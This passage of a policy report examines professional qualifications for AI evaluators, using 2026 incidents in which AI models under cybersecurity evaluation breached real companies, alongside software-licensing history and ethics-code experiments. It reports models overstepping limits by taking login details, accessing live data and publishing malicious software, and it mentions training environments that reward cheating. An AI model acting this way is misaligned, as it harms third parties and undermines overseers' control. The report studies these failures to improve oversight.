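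These rules could deter misconduct if members expected IST to use them. But the committee decides how much of each case to publish and can keep a censure private. A lack of published cases could therefore mean that members behave well, that nobody complains, or that IST handles complaints privately.

A small scheme may also have no expulsions by chance. If a register of 200 people expels one member in every 1,000 each year on average, the chance of no expulsions in three years is about 55%, even though the committee is doing its job. IST could give the public better evidence by publishing how many complaints it receives and upholds each year. It must already record every allegation, and yearly totals wouldn't have to name anyone.

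PECB can suspend people while it investigates serious complaints, and can revoke a certificate if the holder violates its code of ethics. It can also revoke certificates from people who don't pay their maintenance fees or complete enough professional development. A total number of revocations would mix dishonest auditors with people who had changed jobs and let their certificates lapse, so the figures would need to be broken down by reason to be useful.

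The rules matter just as much to a member who is trying to behave well. If Joan refuses to drop an unfavourable test from a report, she can point to IST's *Code of Professional Conduct*, which requires members to ensure that their professional advice is objective and reliable, and to consider the public interest. This gives her some support, although the code was not written for AI and has no rule about reporting every test.

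She is in a weaker position if she wants to tell anyone outside the company. The code forbids members to "improperly disclose" information that could harm a present or past employer's business, but does not explain when disclosure would be proper. Members also owe a "primary loyalty" to their employers, their colleagues, the community and the environment, and the code does not specify which comes first when they conflict.

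The disciplinary procedure creates a further risk for Joan. IST can uphold a complaint against a member on the grounds that an employer has imposed a major disciplinary sanction on them. If Joan's company imposed such a sanction on her for refusing to drop the test, it could then report her to IST and cite that sanction as the breach. The committee has discretion and might well take her side, but a code intended to protect evaluators should make an explicit exception for people whose employers punish them for following it.

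IST lists mentoring, events and professional development support among the benefits for RPAI holders, but no legal or financial help for members in Joan's position.

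## Evaluators and safety engineers at frontier AI developers: what a qualification would have to cover

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, usually run a dangerous-capability evaluation on each model before releasing it. Neither IST nor PECB requires candidates to run one, so a qualification for this work would have to be based on what the job involves.

### One evaluation from commission to report

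Suppose a developer asks Joan's firm whether its new model could help a dishonest employee steal data from a company's database. Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm that tests models for several leading developers, built a similar test and describes it in *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

Joan first has to define the threat. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science by public bodies in nine countries and the EU, asks evaluators to decide why they are testing, define precisely what they will measure, and justify the link between their tasks and the real world. A quiz on database security would be a poor choice, because a model could answer every question and still be unable to carry out the theft. An examination can check whether Joan spots this kind of mismatch in a printed example. It is harder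 to examine whether she can choose a good test from scratch, so assessors would do better to read her past evaluations and question her about her choices.

Next, Joan has to get the model's best performance, which evaluators call capability elicitation. A model may refuse, misread the task or lack a tool it needs, and she could then report that it is harmless when she has only tested it badly. She can also err in the other direction by tuning her prompts so closely to her own test items that the score is a poor guide to how the model performs on anything else. The international network wants evaluators to record each change they make, the reason for it and its effect. Those records would be useful in a portfolio, but supervised practice suits this skill best. An assessor could give Joan a model whose abilities an experienced team has already measured, without telling her the result, and see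 how close she gets.

She also has to seal the test environment off from real systems, because she is about to instruct a model to attack something. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out four precautions for outside testers who work with reduced safeguards. They should keep the environment off the internet by default and check this before every evaluation, look for weaknesses in the environment before the real test, tell the model exactly what is out of bounds, and monitor each run so that they can stop it. Joan could recite all four in an examination and still overlook an open connection. It would be more convincing to hand her an environment with a hidden fault and see whether she finds it before she starts the model. (The assessors would need to change the fault regularly, since candidates talk to each other.)

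Statistics is the part that suits a written examination. The same input can produce different outputs, as fathomai points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, so one run proves little. If the model fails all 20 attempts at Joan's task, and the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, and a criminal could keep trying. Rare events are even harder to rule out. If something goes wrong in one run in 10,000, an evaluator who checks 1,000 runs at random has less than a 10% chance of seeing it.

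Then Joan writes her report. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating what the evaluation was for and what kind of user it was meant to represent. Joan also has to leave some things out, because a full account of a successful attack could help an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute lists what to share as an open question, so an examiner would have no agreed answer to mark against. Assessors could learn more by comparing one of her old reports with the raw records of the test, but those records are usually confidential to the client. A professional body would have to negotiate access with developers or create its own specimen tests.

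Throughout, Joan's firm would like the developer to hire it again. She can learn the rules on conflicts of interest, and some new laws impose such rules on auditors, but no assessor can recreate the pressure she would feel when a large client is displeased. Changing how evaluators are paid might do more to protect her independence. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund, starting with the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers. The money would still come from the companies being tested, but no single company could punish Joan's firm by withholding a fee.

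A safety engineer inside the developer needs some different skills. Models learn partly by attempting tasks in practice environments, and a faulty environment can reward them for cheating. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing these environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. An assessor could measure that kind of error by mixing known faults into a reviewer's queue. The queue would have to be as long as a real one, because someone who reviews ten environments carefully in an afternoon may be much less careful with three hundred.

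### The tests that reached real companies

The isolation step failed in 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during tests in Irregular's environments. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet. In the worst incident, a model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

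Meta and OpenAI confirmed similar breaches in Irregular's tests, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google later confirmed, on 18 September, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal had reported the breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

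Anthropic had not noticed its own incidents at the time. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a different test and attacked Hugging Face. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed them either. US Representative Casar's office argued in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's systems would ever have caught the breaches. Anthropic's first search of the records also missed a fourth incident, from January, which it found in August while collecting material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

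Both companies accept some responsibility. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, says either company could have caught the fault with better checks, and is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. Irregular says it left internet access on unintentionally, and its staff failed to notice that a fictional company in one test shared its name with a real website. It also says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations. Neither company names anyone whose job was to check the connection.

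Accounts differ on how much the open connection explains. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) treats the breaches as a failure of supplier management, since one company's faulty environment lay behind all of them. Anthropic took a similar view in July, when it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, concluding that the models had interpreted signs of the real internet in a biased way and had acted recklessly. One model, Mythos 5, stopped only when the researchers made the evidence unambiguous. A qualification for evaluators could cover the open connection, but a model that keeps attacking despite signs that it is on the real internet is a problem for safety engineers.

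The main consequences for the companies were interruptions and extra checks. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and has since resumed external ones with the new precautions. It also signed an agreement giving METR access to staff and confidential information for an initial eight-week investigation. Irregular disabled the faulty evaluation and promised a white paper on safer testing. Google says it notified the authorities, but in August The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* could not establish whether regulators or police had opened an investigation.

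Consequences for individuals are harder to find. Anthropic describes its approach as a "blameless postmortem", an inquiry into causes that does not assign personal fault. Neither its reports nor Irregular's mention anyone losing a job, and the work did not require a credential that could be revoked.

### What a professional duty would have added

A professional code could have required every evaluator to confirm personally that a test was sealed before starting it. Members at Irregular would have owed that duty whichever developer was paying, whereas the precautions Anthropic introduced after the breaches cover only organisations that test Anthropic's own models. Nobody can show that the duty would have prevented the breaches, and an evaluator who shared the misunderstanding might still have signed in good faith. But it would have required someone to check, and investigators would have known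 which evaluator to ask.

An evaluator with a 48-hour deadline may have to choose between checking the environment and finishing the test. A professional code could require her to finish the check or decline the work, but this would help only if rival firms had the same rule. Otherwise, the client could go to a faster firm.

A duty to disclose would probably have made more difference after the breaches than before them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google decided it did not need to announce its incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. Irregular says that it told all the affected developers in late July. Yet in August it declined to tell The Record whether clients other than the three already known had the same problem. Irregular also wrote in its own account that it had waited for "all relevant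 customers" to comment publicly, although Google had not yet done so. Client confidentiality, which professional codes usually protect, may well explain the silence. A code for evaluators would therefore have to specify when the public's interest in a breach outweighs the client's interest in privacy, and perhaps allow a notice that describes the fault without naming the client.

The quality of disclosure also varied. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", because Irregular gave no dates, no total number of incidents and no criteria for checking its improvements. When the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions, the institute published the number of incidents, the model's name and the times of detection, and committed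 to an independent review. It did this without a professional code for evaluators, though having no paying clients to protect probably made disclosure easier.

Discipline could discourage disclosure. If a professional body expels an engineer for leaving a connection open, the next engineer who does so has a reason to hide it. A sensible code would be lenient about honest mistakes that engineers report promptly and reserve expulsion for concealment.

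### Standards that evaluators have written

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. A developer or regulator could use it to judge whether the arrangements for a test were independent, but would still need another way to find out whether the person running it was competent.

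The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI staff, works on standards for audits of AI developers. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, Miles Brundage and colleagues set out eight principles for such audits, including independence, rigour, access to information and continuous monitoring. They also propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should remain reliable even against deception. A qualification could use similar levels, since someone who can do a time-limited audit may not have the skills for the highest level.

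There is less published guidance on containment. The international network's document, published in July 2026, the same month as Anthropic's disclosure, leaves the testing of agents, including the configuration of sealed environments, to other publications. An examiner who relied on it alone would have had no questions on the step that failed. Anthropic's precautions help fill this gap, and Irregular's white paper may too, but Anthropic is a client and Irregular is a supplier. Clients are unlikely to write rules that limit their own discretion. Frontier Model Forum (2025), for instance, describes outside assessments as a complement to developers' internal teams, for use "where appropriate".

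Evaluators can also raise standards by example. METR (2026) thought others could learn from two security incidents at its own organisation, including the theft of an access key, and published an account of them even though it believed the attackers had obtained no sensitive information. It added that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations.

A standard still needs enough people to apply it, and certifying evaluators does not add to their number. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed METR's access to Anthropic but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents.

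### Would the syllabus expire?

A common objection to any AI qualification is that its contents would be out of date before the certificate expired. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how quickly a test can lose its value. When Epoch released the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between the two results, Epoch corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but these changes cannot explain most of the rise.

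The change took about 14 months, and PECB's certificates last three years. If an evaluator had earned a similar certificate in July 2025, she would not have had to renew it until July 2028. Any exam answer that relied on Tier 4 to separate the best models would have been wrong for the last 22 months of that period.

This objection is strong against examining people on particular tests, but weaker against examining them on methods. The international network tells evaluators to check whether a benchmark is "saturated", meaning that the best models all score too highly for it to distinguish between them. Someone who learned this in 2025 would have known to stop relying on Tier 4 in 2026. NIST, the American standards agency, has kept its proposed standard on AI testing general because the methods are changing so fast. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that an existing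 assurance standard defines the roles in an audit, such as who commissions the work and who carries it out. BABL AI sells audits, so it has an interest in saying the framework is ready, but those roles seem likely to outlast any benchmark.

Supporters of a professional code can add that duties such as independence and honest reporting do not expire, and may matter most when money is at stake. But an honest evaluator could still have left Irregular's connection open. Anthropic now says it must rethink tests with only fictional targets, which had looked low-risk. It also advises testers to phrase limits as instructions ("do not use the internet") rather than as descriptions ("there is no internet"). Someone who qualified in spring 2026 could easily have missed both lessons.

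A workable scheme would probably put the permanent duties in a code, the slower-changing methods in a main examination, and everything else in a short yearly practical test on current models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) recommended a similar division, with a separate appendix on testing advanced general-purpose models because they raise distinctive problems. An appendix should also be easier to revise. The yearly test would be expensive, and the people best able to set it are likely to be the ones developers most want to hire.

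### When an employer orders what the code forbids

Suppose Joan is a safety engineer at a developer in California. A launch is due on Friday, and her manager tells her to start a cyber evaluation without checking that the environment is sealed. Her professional code forbids this, but the code is an agreement between Joan and her professional body, so it doesn't bind her employer. Californian employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason. State law protects employees who refuse to break the law, but an instruction can breach a professional code and still be legal.

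California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, may help Joan if she reports the problem. It prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report certain dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can act on the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Joan needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An unsealed test that might expose a few hundred customer records would probably fall below that threshold.

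Joan would have a stronger case if her manager ordered her to misreport a result, because the act also forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 gives much less protection to staff at an outside firm such as Irregular, since its whistleblower rules are aimed at frontier developers. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to protecting whistleblowers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

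In 2026, some AI staff acted collectively by signing the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for greater coordination on the speed of AI development. Anthropic says that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed it. Signing a letter alongside her own executives would be much safer for Joan than refusing an order alone. But the letter was about the pace of the whole industry, so it would not help her decide what to do about Friday's test.

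She could also resign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that month that he had left before his equity vested, so resigning may have cost him a good deal of money. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay in favour of slowing development. The resignation may have influenced him, but the incidents and the staff letter had already prompted discussion of the subject. Another drawback for Joan is that if she resigns, the company can run the test on Friday with someone less careful.

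A professional body could help by having an experienced evaluator on call to tell her before Friday whether the code forbids what her manager wants. A written code alone is weak protection, and it did not save the jobs of American engineers fired for dissent in the 1970s.

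## Software engineering in the United States: the licence few engineers sought

The closest precedent for a qualification in AI safety is the American attempt to license software engineers. It began in Texas, where state law had reserved the title "engineer" for licensed Professional Engineers (PEs) since 1937. In the 1990s technology companies started awarding certificates such as "Microsoft Certified System Engineer", which worried the state boards that protect the title. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers voted to license software engineering as a speciality.

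### Forty-four licences in four years

No software examination existed yet, so Texas waived the usual examinations for experienced applicants. Donald Bagert, a member of the board's software advisory committee, explained in the magazine Communications of the ACM that these applicants needed at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree, and endorsements from more professional engineers than usual. The board also looked at their applications more closely.

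By May 2002, 44 people held a current licence with software as their speciality. Bagert had met about three-quarters of them and was impressed by their experience and professionalism. But anyone who used the waiver had worked for at least 12 years and persuaded several PEs to vouch for them, so they were probably good engineers before they applied.

In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, two professors at the Houston university judged that four years of licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". None of their students had asked about it, and graduates at Texan software companies told them it was basically invisible there. The professors had been sceptical from the outset and had expected licensing to do harm, so the result contradicted their prediction too. The only change they reported was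 that Rice had renamed its software engineering course "software construction".

### Whether any test could assure safety

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, had at first agreed to help write a licensing examination with the IEEE Computer Society, part of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). But in May 1999 the ACM's council declared licensing "premature". According to the ACM's account in its magazine, Communications of the ACM, it left the societies' joint committee in June 2000 because it thought the Texas request was taking over the committee's work. The two societies had also worked on a code of ethics together, and researchers later ran an experiment on whether the ACM's own code changes engineers' decisions.

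*Not Now, Not Like This*, published in Communications of the ACM, sets out the council's reasoning. The Texas board had told an ACM panel that it wanted to license software engineers to assure public safety. The council concluded that no test could show that the people who passed it would never write a program that endangered the public. A structural engineer can check a design against a building code, but programmers had nothing similar. A licence would give people false confidence that the profession knew how to make software safe.

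John Knight and Nancy Leveson chaired a later ACM task force on safety-critical software and reported its conclusions in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in Communications of the ACM. An IEEE committee was trying to write down what every software engineer should know, but it had left out the special knowledge that safety-critical systems require. The examination format was also a problem. Examiners used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had brought legal challenges over subjective marking. They typically took three years to update an exam, and they set the pass mark at "minimal competence". In most states the resulting licence didn't name a speciality, so engineers had to judge for themselves which work they were qualified to do.

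By contrast, the computer scientist David Parnas favours licensing software developers. In *Software Engineering*, Parnas (2021) agrees that efforts to define a body of knowledge are probably doomed, because much of what developers know becomes irrelevant within a few years. He would instead test what a person can do with a small set of lasting principles. He thinks society depends too heavily on software to keep letting anyone write any kind of it. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX, where people blame bad software design for two crashes that killed hundreds. Many places require electricians to have a licence because bad wiring starts fires, and he sees no reason to treat software differently.

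The ACM council set a standard that no profession meets. A medical licence doesn't guarantee that a doctor will never harm a patient, but few people would abolish it for that reason. A fairer test is whether licensed engineers would make fewer dangerous mistakes than unlicensed ones. On that test, Knight and Leveson have the better argument, because an examination in minimal competence would probably pass nearly everyone a careful employer already trusts with safety-critical work. A harder examination could test the capabilities Parnas describes, but he concedes that nobody has agreed on the list.

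That concession came 22 years after the ACM called licensing premature. It suggests that the council was right about the state of knowledge, but it also shows that a field can remain unready for licensing for decades. Some members of the ACM's panel had hoped that licensing would help the field mature. The council chose research and standards first, and two decades of that work had not produced an agreed syllabus.

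### An examination with 81 candidates

A national examination opened in 2013. The IEEE Computer Society, IEEE-USA, the Texas board and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) helped to develop it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) ran it once a year. NCEES counted 81 candidates over the first five sittings, about 16 a year, and 19 people registered for the sixth. Its rules require a review of any examination with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. After that review, NCEES decided to end the examination, and it held the last sitting in April 2019.

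IEEE-USA InSight partly attributes the small number of applicants to the Fundamentals of Engineering examination, which candidates had to pass first. Many competent software engineers had never studied for it. When Knight and Leveson looked at the exam in 2001, it lasted eight hours and included chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which someone with a computer science degree would have had to learn to get a software licence.

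The hurdle must have put some people off, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the low numbers. Texas let experienced people skip it and still had only 44 licensed software engineers after four years. The fundamentals examination had a section on electrical engineering, yet Knight and Leveson found that only about 10% of electrical engineers were PEs, compared with about 40% of civil engineers.

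### The exemption for industry

Civil and electrical engineers differ in licensing mostly because of the law. In nearly all states, engineers don't need a licence if they work for a company or for the federal government. States mainly require one from people who sell engineering services directly to the public, and from those who design buildings, roads and other works whose plans a state agency must approve. Even then, only the person who authorises the plans needs a licence.

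A civil engineer has a good chance of needing a licence at some point, but an engineer who writes software for a pacemaker manufacturer can spend a whole career without one. Knight and Leveson concluded that virtually everyone who designs or writes safety-critical software would be exempt from licensing. The Texas scheme had the same gap, because it covered consultants but not the employees of companies that made dangerous products.

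The Rice professors gave a rationale for the exemption in their article. A corporation can tell a professional from a charlatan, so it needs less help from the state than a family hiring someone to design a house. This is a reasonable point about hiring, but it does little to address the risk to a patient whose pacemaker has a software fault. The patient had no say in who wrote the software, and the manufacturer may have been in a hurry to sell it.

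The licence offered employees little benefit in return for the study, the annual fees and the risk of being sued. American courts had consistently rejected malpractice claims against software engineers, partly because software engineering was not a licensed profession. Knight and Leveson warned that licensing would make such claims possible, and that insurance in some professions cost as much as $50,000 a year.

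Parnas, who disagrees with them about licensing, reaches a similar conclusion about demand. He thinks any progress on licensing is "almost inconsequential" without what he calls demand-side legislation, laws that reserve certain work for licensed people. Hardly anyone had a reason to take the examination, so its failure is weak evidence of its quality either way.

### Three engineers in San Francisco

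Parnas also expects some employers to resist licensing because licensed engineers are supposed to put public safety before profit. But neither a licence nor a code of ethics guarantees that employees who do so will keep their jobs. In 1972, three engineers on the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) railway were fired after raising safety concerns.

BART was building a system to control its trains automatically. Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, sent his managers five critical memos from 1969 onwards. In one, he predicted that once the system was in full operation, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Max Blankenzee, a programmer analyst, raised similar concerns, and his managers warned him not to become a troublemaker. Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer, objected to the way BART was supervising the installation and testing of equipment. In late 1971, the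 three took their worries to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board, according to Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*. Helix went to the press. The board voted to back its managers, who then identified the three engineers and dismissed them in early March without written reasons. According to Friedlander, Hjortsvang said the general manager had accused them of disloyalty.

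That October, three weeks after BART began carrying passengers, a train overran the station at Fremont, injuring several people. A short circuit had corrupted a speed command, so the train sped up when it should have slowed down. Several independent studies broadly confirmed the engineers' concerns.

Bruder, a licensed PE and member of the California Society of Professional Engineers, had telephoned its president before the board meeting to ask for help. The society investigated, found that the three had acted in the public interest and sent a report to the state senate. Some of its officers, including the same president, then accused the local chapter that had investigated of unethical conduct, because the society's code forbade criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter. But by the end of 1972 the society had dropped out of the case, apparently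 under pressure from members who worked for the engineering firms running the project, according to Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*.

The IEEE became involved later and did more. The engineers had sued BART for $885,000, and in January 1975 the IEEE filed a brief with the court. The IEEE took no position on the facts but argued that an engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten term that the engineer will protect public safety, so an employer who dismisses someone for doing so breaks the contract. BART soon offered a settlement, reportedly $75,000 for all three. The engineers were short of money and had weakened their case by falsely denying to management that they were behind Helix's intervention. They accepted, so the court never ruled on the IEEE's argument. They took between one and two years to re-establish their careers.

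### A hotline that lasted a year

The case led the IEEE to set up a Member Conduct Committee in 1978 that could discipline members who broke its code and support members whose employers punished them for following it. The committee soon backed Virginia Edgerton, who had warned that a new police dispatch system was slowing New York's 911 emergency service. Her project director had dismissed her for going over his head, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Virginia Edgerton*. She didn't get her job back despite the IEEE's support, and the city never acknowledged a problem, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Passionate Proponent of Professional Ethics for Engineers*.

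After that, the support function went almost unused for 18 years. Unger, who chaired the IEEE's ethics committee in 1997 and 1998, thinks this was because hardly any members knew it existed. Over the same period the committee used its disciplinary powers once.

In August 1996 the IEEE opened an ethics hotline, where experienced engineers volunteered informal advice to members. It received one or two enquiries a week. One engineer reported that his managers had told him to falsify test results on computer chips. Another had found that a misplaced valve in an infant respirator could expose babies to dangerous lung pressure. Two callers later received formal support, the first to do so since Edgerton. The volunteers also told some callers that they would probably do better to drop the matter and look for another job.

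The IEEE's executive committee closed the hotline after a year because its lawyers feared lawsuits. Unger had asked other organisations about this risk. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants took more than 7,000 calls a year on its own ethics line, and nobody had sued it over them. An IEEE task force found that insurance would cost about $5,000 a year for $1 million of cover and recommended reopening the line, but the executive committee refused. A plan for a fund to support dissenting engineers with members' donations also failed. The IEEE's lawyer worried that the fund might endanger the organisation's tax status, and then that asking the tax authorities about it might prompt them to look into other things.

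In 2005 the IEEE formally barred its committee from getting involved in ethical disputes between employers and employees, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*. Unger contributed to that article too, so most of this history comes from people who wanted the services back. They say the board never published its reasons. The IEEE's 2022 bylaws contain a section headed "Requests for Support", but its 2026 description of the committee emphasises policy advice and education, so it is unclear how much help a member could expect today.

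Even when support was available, it came late. The IEEE stepped in only after the BART engineers and Edgerton had lost their jobs. Only the hotline could reach people earlier.

### How far AI safety work is in the same position

Safety engineers at AI developers are employees, and no law requires them to have a credential. The same conditions did the most damage to the software licence. Britain's plan to start with third-party auditors would repeat the pattern in Texas, where the rules applied to consultants but not to the people building the product. The ACM's warning about false assurance also applies. If a registered evaluator signs a report that finds no dangerous capability, readers may take the signature as proof that the field knows how to rule one out.

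Licensing is more promising for outside evaluators, because they produce reports that people other than the client rely on. In this they are more like the civil engineer who approves the plans for a bridge than a programmer at a pacemaker company. A legislature could require a qualified person to sign a frontier model's evaluation before the model is released, without licensing everyone involved. That would create the demand that the software examination never had, and address one of Knight and Leveson's practical objections, that nobody could say which of the many people involved in a software project should need a licence.

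A new body could also write its own entry requirements, so candidates would not have to study unrelated subjects such as thermodynamics. But there are so few frontier evaluators that even if all of them sat its examination, it could have as few candidates as the software one did. Fees alone would be unlikely to pay for a practical test that changed every year, so a government or some other funder would have to subsidise it.

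Joan, the evaluator from earlier sections, would have somewhat better legal protection than the BART engineers if she worked for a developer in California. They had to rely on an untested argument about their contracts, whereas SB 53 protects some staff who report catastrophic risks. She would still need her professional body's help in the many disputes that fall below the law's threshold. The Californian engineers' society gave way when members who worked for the contractors objected, and a body for frontier AI would draw its members from even fewer employers. Such a body would be wise to secure independent funding and insurance for an advice line before the first difficult call, and to make the line hard for a nervous board to close.

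## Experiments on codes of ethics, oaths and professional identity

The ACM rejected licensing for software engineers, but since 1972 it has had a code of ethics intended as a basis for ethical decisions. It updated the code in 2018, for the first time since 1992, and that same year three researchers reported an experiment on whether the code affects developers' decisions. Other researchers have run experiments on oaths and professional identity, often letting participants gain real money by lying. The researchers choose at random who sees the code or takes the oath, so a selection effect is unlikely to explain the results.

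### Eleven dilemmas for software developers

For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as its lead developer. About half read that the ACM code was central to the company's culture and saw a short version of it, with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

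Everyone then answered 11 short dilemmas, most of them based on questions programmers had posted online. They could choose between two actions or say they were unsure. One dilemma asked whether they would copy data onto a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, for students or professionals. In the hard-drive dilemma, 84% of professionals chose to stay at the office whether or not they had seen the code. The researchers tracked whether students had looked at the code properly, and leaving out the two who apparently hadn't did not change the result.

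Another dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a diesel car's emissions only when it detected an official test. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics would have written software to evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't see it. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a code will stop people from gaming safety tests. Of the 105 professionals, 100 also said ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

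Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the software. The other students were significantly more willing to write it. The researchers suggest that developers may make better decisions when they can connect their work to a well-known case. But the study didn't randomly assign which students knew about Volkswagen, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway. An experiment could test the idea by teaching a randomly chosen half of a class of evaluators about the 2026 tests that reached real companies.

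### What the experiment could have missed

The groups were too small to detect a modest effect. If a dilemma divides professionals evenly, a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting the code's effect only if the code shifts the result by at least roughly 26 percentage points. For students, the figure is about 33 points. A code that changed the answers of one developer in ten would be well worth having, but detecting that reliably would require almost 400 people in each group.

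The researchers also tested each dilemma separately, so they had to correct for the number of tests. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who didn't. With 11 dilemmas and two sets of participants, a gap like this could have appeared by chance in any of 22 comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than it would be if it were the only result.

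The comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what the code added to that general statement. Both the code and the statement may have had some effect. The experiment also measured what people said they would do, because pilot interviews with software engineering researchers suggested that participants might be uncomfortable discussing dilemmas they had faced.

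A long-standing member of a professional body may have studied its code in training, heard colleagues refer to it and known someone who lost their membership for breaking it. The experiment only tested the effect of reading a code once, so it is weak evidence against professional bodies in general, but stronger evidence against a register that merely asks people to sign a code when they join.

A code also can't influence people who don't know it exists, and only 39 of the 105 professionals knew that the ACM had one. Murphy-Hill still considers it admirable for the ACM to maintain its code, according to NC State's *Code of Ethics Doesn’t Influence Decisions of Software Developers*. McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in other fields in which people who saw a code made fewer unethical decisions, and others that found no significant effect.

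### Bankers thinking about banking

Membership may also work through professional identity, but whether that improves conduct depends on the norms people associate with the profession.

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested this on 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked 61 of them seven questions about their work, such as what their job was. The other 67 answered questions on unrelated subjects, such as how much television they watched. Each person then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. A winning toss was worth about $20, but people received their winnings only if their total was at least as high as that of a randomly chosen participant from a pilot study.

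Nobody could tell whether a particular banker had lied, but an honest group should win about 50% of its tosses. The bankers who had answered unrelated questions reported winning 51.6%, which is close enough to 50% to be chance. Those who had just thought about their jobs reported 58.2%, and Cohn and colleagues estimate that 26% of them cheated.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 133 people from other industries, and questions about work did not make them cheat more. Questions about banking did not make 222 students cheat more either, so thinking about money is an unlikely explanation. The researchers attributed the bankers' cheating to the culture of banking. Bankers who had thought about their jobs were also more likely to agree that financial success determines social status.

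The figures for other industries complicate this account. People in those industries who answered unrelated questions reported winning 59.8% of their tosses, slightly more than the bankers who were thinking about banking. The bankers in the comparison group were unusually honest, and thinking about work brought the other bankers closer to everyone else. People in other industries who answered questions about work reported winning 55.8% of their tosses, four percentage points less than those who answered unrelated questions. Chance could explain that difference, but if it is real, thinking about their profession made these people more honest.

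Stöckl (2015) argued in *Dishonest or professional behavior?* that the data on bankers were open to another interpretation. But the idea that reminding people of an identity can affect their honesty has some support outside banking. The group that studied the bankers also found that prison inmates cheated more in a coin-tossing game when reminded of their criminal past, according to Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*.

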